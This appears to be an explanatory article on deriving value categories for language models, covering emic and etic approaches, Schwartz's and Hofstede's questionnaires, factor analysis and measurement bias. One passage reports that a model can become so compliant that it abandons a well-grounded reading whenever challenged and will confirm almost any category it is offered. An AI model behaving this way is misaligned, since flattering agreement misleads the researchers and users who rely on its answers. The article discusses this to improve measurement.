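# Emic and etic derivation of value categories for language models

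## The emic–etic distinction and the terms needed to measure values

Emic and etic are terms from linguistics and anthropology for two ways of describing a group of people. An emic description uses the categories that members of the group themselves use. An etic description uses categories that an observer brings from outside and intends to apply to many groups. Psychologists who compare values across countries adopted the terms because any questionnaire about values contains someone's list of possible values.

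The same choice arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. To find out which values a model expresses, researchers score its output against a set of value categories, which are named groups of things that people hold important, such as security or achievement. An organised set of these categories, often in levels, is a value taxonomy, and a person's or model's scores on it form a value profile. If the taxonomy has no category for something a community cares about, the profile cannot show it.

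### Pike, Harris and the meaning of emic

The American linguist Kenneth Pike went to live with Mixtec people in southern Mexico in 1935. He learned their language without sharing any other language with them, according to *Kenneth Lee Pike* (Headland, 2004). Someone in that position hears many differences between sounds and does not know which of them matter. Pike coined emic and etic in 1954 from the endings of phonemic and phonetic, two words for this problem.

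Phonetics describes the sounds of speech in general, while phonemics describes the contrasts that speakers of a particular language use to tell words apart. In the English word "paper", for example, the first p is aspirated, meaning that a puff of air follows it, and the second has hardly any. A phonetician writes down two sounds, but English speakers count both as the same p, and no two English words differ only in which p they contain. In Mandarin, the same difference can change a word's meaning. With the same falling tone, the syllable with the unaspirated sound (*bà* in the standard romanisation) means "dad" and the syllable with the aspirated sound (*pà*) means "to fear". Two words that differ in a single sound are called a minimal pair, and this one shows that aspiration is a phonemic difference in Mandarin, whereas in English it is only a phonetic one.

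Pike extended the idea to all human behaviour. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) describes his etic approach as starting from a classification that the researcher devises in advance, much as the International Phonetic Alphabet has a symbol ready for every speech sound. An emic approach studies one culture at a time and looks for the distinctions that its members treat as significant, consciously or not. Pike's example was two identical statements on the floor of a parliament, one made to promote a bill and the other to delay it. An observer who records only the words will put them in the same category. Pike wanted to use both standpoints together, like the two images in a stereoscope, but he thought the emic one gave deeper insight and treated etic categories mainly as a starting point.

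The anthropologist Marvin Harris took up the terms in the 1960s and used them differently. In *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (1976), he defines an emic statement as one that rests on distinctions the people under study regard as meaningful, real or appropriate, and an etic statement as one that rests on distinctions the community of scientific observers judges appropriate. These definitions are close to Pike's, but Harris disagreed with him about how an observer finds out what insiders distinguish. Pike's test was that two units differ emically only when they draw different responses from people acting within the system. Harris thought this too loose, because watching people react shows an observer how they behave but leaves the observer to guess what they think. In a small Brazilian town, he saw children going to school in one shoe. An observer might reasonably have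 guessed that they liked going barefoot. When he asked, children and parents told him that two shoes were better, and that brothers and sisters were sharing a pair to save money.

Asking insiders also has limits, which Harris illustrated with the word "paper". An English speaker can reliably say whether two utterances are the same word, but an investigator cannot rely on that speaker's conscious analysis of whether the two p's in "paper" are one unit or two. The evidence for an emic category is therefore insiders' judgements of sameness and fitness, and insiders need not be able to state the category. Harris added that a supposed emic rule should be accepted or rejected according to how well it predicts the judgements insiders give when asked, a test that will matter for anyone who proposes a list of values. If two rival rules predict equally well, the observer has no ground for calling one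 more real than the other.

Harris disagreed with Pike more sharply about the purpose of etic categories. Pike expected an emic description to gradually replace an etic one, though "probably never in practice" completely. Harris held that etic analysis produces its own results, which may contradict what insiders report. In his best-known case, which Mostowlansky and Rota retell, farmers in southern India told him that they fed and treated all calves alike, but the figures showed male calves dying significantly more often. Local farmers had no use for male draught animals and a religious prohibition ruled out slaughter, so Harris concluded that they were starving the male calves and attributing the deaths to the males' weakness. In the later debate, Pike replied that scientists are insiders too, so their etic categories are the emic categories of a scientific community. Harris answered that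 accepting this would mean giving up on a science of social life.

Pike and Harris debated the distinction at the 1988 annual meeting of the American Anthropological Association in Phoenix, for four and a half hours before some 600 anthropologists. They did not settle on one definition, and the terms have since drifted. Many writers use emic to mean "specific to one culture" and etic to mean "universal". Harris had already objected to that usage because it doesn't specify how a category was derived. He insisted that researchers must test how widely a category drawn from insiders' judgements recurs elsewhere. His objection is a good reason to separate where a category came from and how widely it applies, since a value category can come from one community's own vocabulary and still turn up in twenty others.

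### Imposed etic, emic, derived etic

From 1969 onwards, the cross-cultural psychologist John Berry developed the distinction into a research procedure. Researchers nearly always begin with a concept from their own culture. If they apply it in another culture without testing whether it fits, it is an imposed etic. Berry thought this starting point unavoidable but objected to stopping there. The next step is an emic study of the second culture, in which the researcher sets the imported concept aside as far as possible and looks for the distinctions people there make. The researcher then compares the two sets of categories. Where they overlap, the shared part is a derived etic, a category that can justifiably be applied to both cultures. Where they do not overlap, Berry's procedure does not allow the cultures to be compared on that concept.

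Suppose a researcher's list of values from her own culture includes "achievement", meaning personal success that others recognise. She asks people in a second culture to sort statements about success, and they group doing well in examinations with repaying one's parents. The overlap between her category and theirs might be effort towards a goal that one's community respects. This category is narrower than her original one, and a score on it would mean roughly the same in both cultures. Repaying one's parents remains an emic category of the second culture until somebody looks for it elsewhere.

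In *Toward a New Approach to the Study of Personality in Culture* (2011), Fanny Cheung, Fons van de Vijver and Frederick Leong sorted existing personality testing into three approaches. The etic approach imports an instrument and tries to establish measurement equivalence, meaning that it measures the same thing on the same scale in each group. The emic approach, which psychologists often call indigenous, builds an instrument within and for one culture. The combined emic–etic approach builds an instrument from local material and then tests it together with imported ones to see which local categories duplicate the imported ones. They recommended the combined approach and illustrated it with one project from China and one from South Africa.

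### Values, traits and Schwartz's circle

The Chinese project measured personality traits rather than values, which limits what value researchers can borrow from it. A trait is how someone typically behaves, thinks or feels, while a value is what they consider important. "I keep my desk tidy" is a trait item and "It is important to me that things are in order" is a value item. Someone whose desk is always messy can truthfully agree with the second. Traits and values correlate, in some pairs quite strongly, but a trait factor from a questionnaire does not necessarily have a matching value. The project's methods for building a local list are therefore safer to borrow than its categories.

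The most widely used list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992) gives its classic form. He defined values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. He derived ten basic values from needs he thought every society faces: those of the body, of coordinated social life and of group survival. The values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They form a circle in roughly that order, with universalism next to self-direction and tradition sharing a segment with conformity. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while opposite values conflict, as when the pursuit of power over others conflicts with concern for everyone's welfare. The circle has two main oppositions: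 openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. If the circle is correct, the correlations between any one value and the others should fall as one moves away from it and rise again on the way back. The circle also makes a person's priorities among values matter more than the raw ratings. Because most people call most values important, Schwartz advised correcting for each person's average rating before comparing scores between people.

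### The statistics in one small example

Most claims that a set of value categories "holds" rest on factor analysis, a method that groups measures that rise and fall together into a few underlying dimensions, the factors. Imagine that several hundred people rate how important four words are to them: respect, modesty, adventure and curiosity. People who rate respect highly tend to rate modesty highly as well, and the same goes for adventure and curiosity, while ratings across the two pairs have little to do with each other. An analysis that extracts two uncorrelated factors might give these invented figures:

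| Word | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| respect | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| modesty | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| adventure | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| curiosity | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each figure is a loading, a number usually between -1 and 1 that shows how closely a measure follows a factor. Multiplying two words' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation that the factors imply between the words. For respect and modesty it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 0.56, and for respect and adventure it is zero. Squaring a loading gives the share of a word's variation that the factor accounts for, so Factor 1 accounts for 64% of the differences in people's ratings of respect. The squares in the first column add up to 1.17, and dividing this by the number of words, four, gives the variance explained by Factor 1, about 29% of all the variation. Factor 2 explains about 25%. The remaining 45% or so is particular to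 single words or is noise.

The method does not name its factors. A researcher who sees respect and modesty grouped together might label the factor "deference", "humility" or "good manners", and that choice can reintroduce an outside category even when the words were carefully collected locally. The method also cannot produce a factor for something that none of the words describe.

Cronbach's alpha describes how well a group of items hangs together as one scale. When the items have equal spread, it depends only on their number k and their average correlation r:

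alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Respect and modesty have a correlation of 0.56, which gives an alpha of 0.72, just above the customary minimum of 0.70. But a long scale can have a high alpha even if its items share little. For example, twelve items that correlate at only 0.25 give an alpha of 0.80.

The analysis so far is exploratory, meaning the researcher lets every word load on every factor and sees what pattern comes out. Real studies need at least three or four words per factor, because the four words here do not contain enough information to determine two freely estimated factors. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a pattern that the researcher specifies beforehand, for instance that respect and modesty load only on one factor and adventure and curiosity only on the other. It then measures how far the correlations implied by this pattern are from the observed ones. Running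 both analyses on the same people is a weak test, because the pattern came from their answers, so the confirmatory analysis needs a new sample.

Two numbers usually summarise the result. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the proposed pattern fits than a baseline in which no measures correlate, and it runs from 0 to 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, or roughly per correlation that the model could have got wrong, and lower is better. *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis* (Hu and Bentler, 1999) proposed a CFI of about 0.95 or more and an RMSEA of about 0.06 or less as signs of good fit, though many researchers accept looser cutoffs of 0.90 and 0.08.

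CFI and RMSEA can disagree. Suppose that 301 new people rate the four words and that the misfit statistic, chi-square, is 4 for the two-factor pattern and 206 for the baseline. Four words have six correlations, and the pattern estimates five parameters from them (four loadings and one correlation between the factors), which leaves one degree of freedom; the baseline has six. CFI is then 1 − (4 − 1)/(206 − 6) = 0.985, which is very good. RMSEA is the square root of (4 − 1)/(1 × 300), or 0.10, which most textbooks call poor. RMSEA often comes out high in models with so few degrees of freedom, which is one reason to treat the cut-offs as conventions and to look at the loadings as well.

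### What goes into a value profile of a model

Profiling a language model's values requires a taxonomy, material to score and a scorer. The material can be questionnaire answers, where the researcher gives the model items from a human survey and records its ratings. It can be text that the model generates, such as advice on a family quarrel, in response to situations the researcher has chosen. Or it can be real conversations, where users bring the situations and the researcher has far less control. Results from these materials may differ, for much the same reason that what Harris's farmers said did not match his figures. A rating of how important honesty is and a reply to someone who wants help with an excuse are different kinds of evidence.

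For a questionnaire, the scorer is a key that assigns each item to a category. For running text, it may be human coders, a classifier (a program trained to apply the categories) or a second language model that receives the category definitions with each passage. If a user wants to leave a steady job to study music, and the model recommends talking to their parents first and keeping some savings, a scorer using Schwartz's ten values would probably mark the reply as conformity and security. If the taxonomy instead had a category for obligations to parents, the same scorer would put the advice about parents there, and the model's profile would change even though its reply had not.

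Factor analysis and alpha rely on differences among respondents, usually several hundred people. One model that answers the same survey several hundred times is still a single respondent with some randomness in its output, and the factors in those answers may reflect the wording of the prompts more than any structure of values. Researchers can vary the prompts, assign the model different personas or compare many models, but each method produces a different kind of variation.

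## Deciding who counts as the insider when the subject is a language model

An emic description records distinctions that insiders make. Harris could ask schoolchildren why they wore one shoe, but someone building an emic list of values for a language model first has to decide whom to ask. There are four plausible candidates.

| Candidate insider | Raw material | Who could confirm or reject a category |
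|---|---|---|
| The human community in whose language the model answers | Its words for values, its writing, its members' judgements | Members of the community |
| The body of text the model produces | Replies, stories and advice, in any quantity | Nobody directly; a researcher can check whether the category predicts further text |
| The model's statements about its own values | Questionnaire answers, self-descriptions, explanations | The model, when someone asks it again |
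| The developer's document describing the intended character | Named values, priorities, examples of conduct | The staff who write and revise it |

### The human community

One argument for treating the human community as the insider comes from the philosophy of language. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen imagine a speaker, Lucy, who learned the name "Peano" from other people and whose only belief about Peano is false. She still refers to Peano when she uses the name, because the people she learned it from do. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model's words can refer in the same way if the model is part of a linguistic community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disputes this because a speaker's intentions also help determine what a word refers to.

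Researchers can derive value categories for a language model without settling whether it means anything by its words. The argument in *Technohybridism* (2026), for example, requires only that human readers take those words as meaningful. Someone in Chengdu who asks a chatbot about losing face will read the answer as other Chinese speakers would.

Community members can also reject a proposed value category. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) introduces a benchmark covering six domains, built from knowledge that the Igbo community in Nigeria verified rather than from outside templates. It tests cultural knowledge, not values, but a community could verify a list of values in the same way. *Plurification in/of language technology* (2026) warns that such work becomes extractive when communities only supply data and have no part in the design.

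Members will disagree, and the builder's choice of question matters. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, point out that literary scholars can reject a reading of a text and still recognise that its evidence is good. So "Is this how you would put it?" and "Is this a fair account of how people here talk?" are separate questions, and a category could pass one and fail the other. They also warn that the conventions of expert communities can exclude voices, which is a reason to recruit non-scholars too and to keep each person's judgement, not only the majority's.

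The strongest objection to treating the human community as the insider is that a list of values drawn from it describes people, and the model may not share those values. Language is also a poor boundary for a community, since English-language replies go to readers in both Lagos and Leeds. *CulturePark* (2024) acknowledges that language is only a part of culture but still divides cultures by it, partly because most benchmarks are sorted by language.

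There is some evidence that models do not write from inside the communities they write about. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) used 4,000 prompts to have five models write interview scripts as a reporter talking to local people in ten countries. Another model judged whether each reporter sounded like an insider. On average, the reporters did in over 88% of the scripts set in the United States, but in scripts set in China they sounded like outsiders 42% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Reporters written by Qwen and DeepSeek, which come from Chinese companies, sounded like outsiders in 45% and 52% of the scripts set in China, compared with 9% and 21% of those set in the United States. All five models are now old, and four were small.

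These figures measure tone, which can change without any insider taking part. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a prompt that explains the emic and etic perspectives to the model and guides it to think as if it had done long-term fieldwork. That may improve the answers, but what counts as emic still depends only on the model. Even human readers do not always agree on what sounds like an insider. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label replies as insider or outsider in stance, then asked two people to check the labels. One accepted every insider label and the other accepted 75%.

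A newer difficulty is that people now read and write with these models. *Technohybridism* asks whether a community's use of words changes once model text enters that use. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western styles. Anyone who collects a community's value terms from recent web text may therefore pick up some that came from a model.

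### The model's text, its self-descriptions and its developer's document

A model's text is plentiful and certainly contains cultural patterns. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024) argues that this is unsurprising, since all language use enacts cultural concepts and models learn from human language. But text makes a problematic insider because it cannot be asked whether a category is right. Harris wanted to accept or reject an emic rule by how well it predicted insiders' judgements. Here a category can only predict more text, and if two rival lists predict it equally well, no one can say that one of them puts a boundary in the wrong place.

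A language model will answer fluently when asked about itself, but it is unclear whether its answers count as testimony. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan considers the objection that language models cannot have "their own words". He replies that it is then unclear whose words they are, because a web search at the time could not find many of the more striking phrases. This is decent evidence that the phrases were new, but a new phrase can still be an inaccurate report. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid the issue by treating a model's "values" as systematic response patterns and making no claim about an inner state. They also ask about construct equivalence, meaning whether a word such as "values" means the same thing when applied to a model as when applied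 to a person.

A more practical objection is that models tend to agree. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that a model can become so compliant that it gives up a well-grounded reading whenever someone challenges it. Such a model will confirm almost any category. One easy check is to mix the proposed categories with decoys, such as real category names attached to the wrong definitions, and count how many decoys the model also accepts as its own.

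Some developers publish a description of the character they want their models to have, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A document like this is emic in a narrow sense, because it records the distinctions that one company's staff make when they talk about the model, and those staff can correct it. However, it states an intention, and behavior can differ from what people say, as it did for Harris's farmers, who said they fed all their calves alike. Where a developer trains the model on the document, finding its categories in the replies partly shows that the training worked, but does not show that they are the best categories for describing the replies. The document is therefore best used as a list of hypotheses.

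Of the four candidates for insider, only the human community has members who can reject a category because it misdescribes their lives. It is therefore the best choice for someone who wants an emic list of categories to describe the model's text. The resulting profile is emic for the community but still imported for the model, so the categories may not fit the model's replies.

### Bottom-up is not the same as emic

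Researchers often call categories "bottom-up" when they come from data and not from a theory. Such categories are not necessarily emic, because working from data first does not guarantee that the categories follow the insider's distinctions.

Pawar and colleagues collected about 376,000 questions from 57 country-themed forums on Reddit and sorted them into topics, starting from the categories of existing benchmarks and a published word taxonomy. While checking the results, they found so many questions about names that they added a category for them, which none of the source lists had. This induction improved the list, but it was the researchers who decided that the questions belonged together. To call the category emic, one would need evidence that the people posting see choosing a baby's name and asking how to address a colleague as the same kind of question, and they may well not.

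Inducing value categories from a model's text has another problem, because the text may itself be an outsider's account. Wan and colleagues found that "piety", "lantern" and "lunar" were among the words that most distinguished the scripts set in China. A program that built value categories from these scripts would probably produce something like "traditional piety", which would look local even if no Chinese person had any part in it.

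Top-down categories can also come from within a tradition. A Confucian scholar might start from the five constant virtues (benevolence, righteousness, propriety, wisdom and trustworthiness) and sort statements into them. As with any other list, a builder would need to check whether people in China today use these categories to sort what they care about. So the builder should record which material suggested each category and who decided where its boundaries lie.

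### The "machine culture" study

A different answer to the insider problem is that models have a culture of their own. Hu, Peng and colleagues proposed this idea, which they call "machine culture", in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (January 2026). They set out to test the common assumptions that a model reflects its developer's culture and that it switches culture with the language of the prompt, as some bilingual people do.

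One study compared a Chinese developer's models (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 for text and iRAG-1.0 for images) with an American developer's (OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL-E 3), prompting each in Chinese and in English. It ran each of eight tasks 100 times in each of these four conditions, for 3,200 runs in total. The tasks come from research that found differences between East Asians and North Americans. Four concern thinking, such as whether someone pairs a seagull with the sky (a relation) or with a dog (a category). The other four concern emotion, such as whether people would ideally like to feel excited or calm. Four other models scored the pictures and the open-ended text.

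The table gives one main measure for each task. "As in people" means the difference runs in the same direction as in the earlier human studies.

| Task and measure | Chinese / US model | Chinese / English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a landscape: extra objects | 8.1 / 11.5, reversed | 10.7 / 8.9, as in people |
| Describe a scene: objects mentioned | 12.3 / 8.7, as in people | 10.1 / 10.9, reversed |
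| Explain a colleague's lateness: collective causes | 3.17 / 2.81, as in people | 3.05 / 2.93, as in people |
| Pair items: preference for relations | 6.0 / 8.1, reversed | 7.1 / 7.0, no difference |
| Draw a success: calm pictures | 41 / 2, as in people | mixed |
| Choose a face: big smile as ideal | 0.78 / 0.60, reversed | 0.65 / 0.73, as in people |
| Rate ideal feelings: excited states | 4.65 / 4.00, reversed | 4.12 / 4.52, as in people |
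| Describe an ideal state: excited words | 1.88 / 0.06, reversed | 0.44 / 1.50, as in people |

The developer's country predicts the human pattern in only three of the eight rows. Prompt language seems to do better, but the last two rows overstate how well it does. English prompts also raised the scores for calm feelings and calm words, which the human studies suggest Chinese prompts should raise. The simplest reading is that the models used more emotional language of every kind in English. Similarly, ERNIE scored higher than GPT-4o on both excited and calm states, and it rated both individual and collective causes of the colleague's lateness higher.

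In the pairing task, averaging the two models' scores hides the effect of prompt language because it ran in opposite directions. ERNIE scored 5.30 with Chinese prompts and 6.78 with English ones, the reverse of what studies of bilingual people found. The reported averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, the same direction as in bilingual people.

In the ideal feelings task, ERNIE, prompted in English, gave calm positive states the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues call this "service persona camouflage" and attribute it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of replies to train the model. They think this training made the assistant relentlessly positive. That is plausible, but they did not compare a model before and after the training. The prompt also told the model to imagine being a person, so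 the ratings may reflect how it portrays a person's wishes and be poor evidence of any wishes of its own.

These results do not settle whether models have a culture. They show that neither the developer's country nor the prompt language reliably reproduces human differences in these two sets of models. Each country is represented by a single company, so a difference between ERNIE and GPT-4o cannot be attributed to their countries. The 100 runs make the estimate for each model more precise but do not add developers. Each task had only one wording, and the translations changed more than the language. In the lateness task, for example, the late colleague is "Z" in English but has an ordinary name, Xiao Li, in Chinese. Nobody checked the AI scorers against human scorers for these data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

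Hu and colleagues' study used eight tasks that psychologists had designed to separate East Asians from North Americans. It shows that models do not line up along that division, but it does not identify any distinction that models make for themselves, so it does not provide an insider's view. Hershcovich and colleagues describe culture as "learned, shared, and contested patterns of meaning and practice". Training could count as learning, but the study did not look for patterns that several models share, and there are no members who might contest them. Hu and colleagues say that by machine culture they mean only regularities in behaviour, not internalised beliefs or values. "Regularities in behaviour" is therefore the better name, since "culture" suggests a group with a point of view.

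### Whether models have a shared life to be inside

The opposing view is that a model only gives access to what people have made. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, and summarise it with some loss, as a price summarises the state of a market. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and letter writers, and with the workers who rated the model's replies, while the chatbot's character is a fiction in the tradition of Anansi and Peter Rabbit. The essay *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) goes further and describes a model as creating social relations between its users and the people who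 wrote its training text.

If Farrell and colleagues are right, the insiders are the writers of the training text, who belong to very many communities. This view explains well why a model's replies can look Chinese in one task and American in the next. It explains less well the all-positive ratings, which hardly resemble those of any population of writers. Farrell and colleagues also count the human raters among the people behind a model, so they could answer that the ratings reflect what those workers rewarded. They make a stronger claim, that more data and computing power will not turn such models into agents. Others dispute that prediction, but the choice of insider does not depend on it.

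A shared life would require models to affect one another over time, which researchers can look for on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that the average topic of its posts settled quickly, but individual agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents had no shared memory of who mattered on the site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, found many of the statistical regularities seen in human online communities.

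Both findings can be true, because a site's overall activity can show regularities without its members learning from each other. A common culture does require that learning, so the finding about adaptation carries more weight here. Still, both papers date from the site's first weeks, and there were doubts about how many of the posts came from people. Results might differ for agents with longer memories. A chatbot answering one user at a time is even further from having a community.

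### A minimal-pair test for models

Even without an insider, a researcher can find out which distinctions affect a model's replies by borrowing the minimal pair from phonology, two words that differ in one sound, such as *bà* and *pà* in Mandarin. The researcher can write two requests that differ in one feature and see whether the replies differ systematically. The analogy is imperfect because in phonology a speaker decides whether two forms count as the same, and here the researcher has to decide.

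Suppose a user asks whether to lend a month's salary to an elder uncle who has asked for it, and in a second version the request comes from a stranger. These are not yet a minimal pair, because the uncle is a relative, familiar to the user, and older. To isolate kinship, the researcher can compare the uncle with a longtime family friend of the same age. To isolate age, she can compare an older cousin with a younger one. Chinese allows a finer test because it has separate words for a father's elder brother (*bóbo*), a father's younger brother (*shūshu*) and a mother's brother (*jiùjiu*). English uses "uncle" for all three, much as it treats the two p sounds in "paper" as one.

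The researcher also has to decide in advance which differences between replies count. Some systematic differences carry no meaning, like the difference in pronunciation between the two p's in "paper". For example, a reply about lending to an uncle will mention family because the request did. A better measure is whether the reply advises lending, scored by someone who sees it with all references to the borrower masked.

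The test needs many situations, such as a loan, a job reference or a spare bed for a week, and repeated replies to each version. It also needs control pairs, in which the wording changes but the feature does not. Suppose there are 20 situations with 50 replies to each version, and the model advises agreeing 70% of the time for the uncle and 45% for the family friend. If rewording alone shifts the rate by about 8 points, the 25-point gap is worth taking seriously. If the uncle does better in 17 of the 20 situations, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance less than three times in 1,000. This calculation counts situations rather than replies because 50 replies to one request only show how the model handles that request.

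A result like this would show that kinship affects the model's advice, so a list of values with no place for kinship would miss part of what the model does. Like the evidence Pike relied on, it is a difference in response, but it lacks the insiders' explanations that Harris also wanted. It would not show which value is involved, because duty, affection or the expectation of a returned favour could each lead the model to favour the uncle. Further pairs can narrow this down, for instance by comparing an uncle who once paid the user's school fees with one who did not.

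The test cannot show that the community makes the same distinction as the model. A model might favour the uncle because its training text is full of stereotypes about dutiful families, like the "piety" in the interview scripts. It might also give everyone the same cautious advice about loans in a place where people would think it shameful to refuse an uncle. To find out, the researcher has to show the same pairs to members of the community and ask whether the advice should differ. Members are also the best source of features to test, since a researcher working alone will find only the contrasts she thinks to try.

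## Starting from an imported list of values

The quickest way to get a value profile of a language model is to borrow a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. Berry called this "import and test", and according to the journal editorial *The Emic-Etic Divide in Test Development and Adaptation*, researchers still bring the vast majority of psychological tests to other cultures this way. The researcher chooses a questionnaire, translates it, gives it to the model many times, corrects the scores for the model's rating habits and compares them with the scores of people or other models.

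### From questionnaire to profile

Researchers who import a list of values mostly choose between Schwartz's questionnaires and one by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) describes a survey in which people rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In Schwartz's later Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as a man who thinks it is important to be creative, and rate how much each person is like them.

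Hofstede's Values Survey Module has 24 scored questions on matters such as work, health and national pride. It gives six scores to a group of people, usually a country, and each score comes from four questions. For example, power distance, which is how far people accept that some have much more power than others, is

power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is the group's average answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that moves the scores into a convenient range.

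The next step is translation. In Schwartz's project, researchers in each country translated the survey and checked it by back-translation, which means translating it back into the original language to see whether the meaning has changed. For all but two languages, Schwartz then had a native speaker do a separate back-translation and sent the local researchers his corrections. Back-translation catches wrong words better than unnatural ones, because a stiff, literal translation is easy to translate back accurately. A native speaker therefore also needs to judge how natural each item sounds. The model under test is a poor choice of translator, since it may make the same mistake in both directions.

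The researcher then asks the model each item many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and varies the wording and the order of the answer options. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used 50 runs because Hofstede recommends 50 respondents per group. It also set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to its maximum so that the answers would vary as they do in a human population. However, 50 runs of one model still come from one respondent.

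The researcher then centres the scores by subtracting each respondent's average over all items, as Schwartz advised. Suppose a model rates items on a six-point scale, with an average of 4.5 over all items, 5.5 on the benevolence items and 3.0 on the tradition items. Its centred scores are 5.5 − 4.5 = +1.0 for benevolence and 3.0 − 4.5 = −1.5 for tradition. A second model with an overall average of 3.5 and averages of 4.5 for benevolence and 2.0 for tradition gets the same centred scores, because all three of its averages are one point lower.

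He and van de Vijver (2017), in *Choosing an adequate design and analysis in cross-cultural personality research*, warn that correcting for rating habits, as centring does, can remove genuine differences between cultures. Centring also cannot recover differences that the scale has cut off, as when Baidu's ERNIE gave every calm feeling the top rating in all 100 runs.

A centred score also depends on the other items in the list. Suppose the questionnaire has 40 items and a researcher adds ten about repaying favours, which the model rates at 5.5 on average. The overall mean rises to (40 × 4.5 + 10 × 5.5) / 50 = 4.7, so benevolence falls to +0.8 and tradition to −1.7, although the model's answers about both are unchanged. Researchers who add local items should therefore centre the original items on the mean of those items alone if they want to compare the scores with existing data.

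The last step is to compare the model's scores with a human baseline. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, argue that interpreting a group's ranking of values correctly requires a baseline drawn from many cultures. People in most countries rank benevolence near the top and tradition near the bottom, so a model that scores +1.0 on benevolence and −1.5 on tradition mostly resembles people in general. If the human baseline were +0.9 and −0.8 (invented figures), the model's distinctive feature would be its low score for tradition.

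### Construct, method and item bias

He and van de Vijver define bias as a difference in scores that does not correspond to a difference in what the test is supposed to measure. They distinguish bias that comes from the concept itself, from the way of testing and from single items.

Construct bias occurs when a concept covers different things in different cultures. The textbook example is filial piety, the qualities of a good son or daughter, which the psychologist David Ho studied. The Western idea is narrower than the Chinese one, which also expects children to look after their parents in old age. A questionnaire about love and respect would therefore miss a large part of filial piety in China. One about obedience alone would probably exaggerate the difference between China and the West.

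Construct bias is more serious when the respondent is a model. Schwartz's survey has an item on honouring parents and elders, but a model has no parents. Its rating might reflect what people write about parents, what the model would advise, or which answers human raters rewarded during training. If a model has anything like filial piety, it is probably a tendency to give certain advice, such as suggesting that a user move home to care for a sick father, and a self-rating does not measure that.

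Method bias comes from the way researchers sample, test and record. In people, its sources include habits such as choosing extreme ratings, and unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions. A model may instead be too familiar with the questions. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that saw test items in training may reproduce memorised patterns, and Hofstede's questions and scoring formulas are easy to find online. Other sources are the order of the options, the required answer format and the treatment of unusable answers. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) replaced unreadable answers with the neutral middle option, which makes a model that often fails to answer look moderate.

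Item bias means that people who hold a value equally strongly still answer one particular item differently, perhaps because of a poor translation. For models, the clearest cases are items that presuppose a body. Two of Hofstede's questions concern the respondent's own mental and physical health, and Zhong and colleagues set both to the neutral option, 3, for every model. Both belong to uncertainty avoidance, which is roughly how uncomfortable people are with unclear situations:

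uncertainty avoidance = 40 × (m18 − m15) + 25 × (m21 − m24) + C

With m18 and m15 fixed at 3, the first part is always zero, so the scores on this dimension depended only on the two questions with the smaller weight.

### Three levels of equivalence

Bias limits which comparisons between groups are legitimate, and psychologists use levels of equivalence to describe which ones remain. Construct equivalence means that the questionnaire measures the same concept in both groups. Metric equivalence means that a one-point difference is also the same size in both. Scalar equivalence adds a common starting point, so the same score indicates the same strength of the value in both.

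He and van de Vijver explain metric equivalence with kilometres and miles, but Celsius and Kelvin fit their definition better. A rise of 10 degrees is the same on both scales, but 20 K is much colder than 20°C. With metric equivalence, a researcher can ask whether older people value tradition more than younger people in each country and compare the size of that gap across countries. She needs scalar equivalence to say that one country values tradition more than another.

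Researchers usually test for these levels with a series of confirmatory factor analyses. They first require the same items to belong to the same factors in both groups, then require equal loadings, and finally require that people with the same level of a value give the same average answer to each item. One model is a single respondent, so it cannot supply the data for these tests. Even data from many models would be unlikely to meet the first requirement, because Schwartz's structure fits model data poorly. Centring cannot replace the tests, because it removes a general tendency towards high ratings but does not correct for training that has raised a model's ratings only on items about kindness.

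### What imported questionnaires find in models

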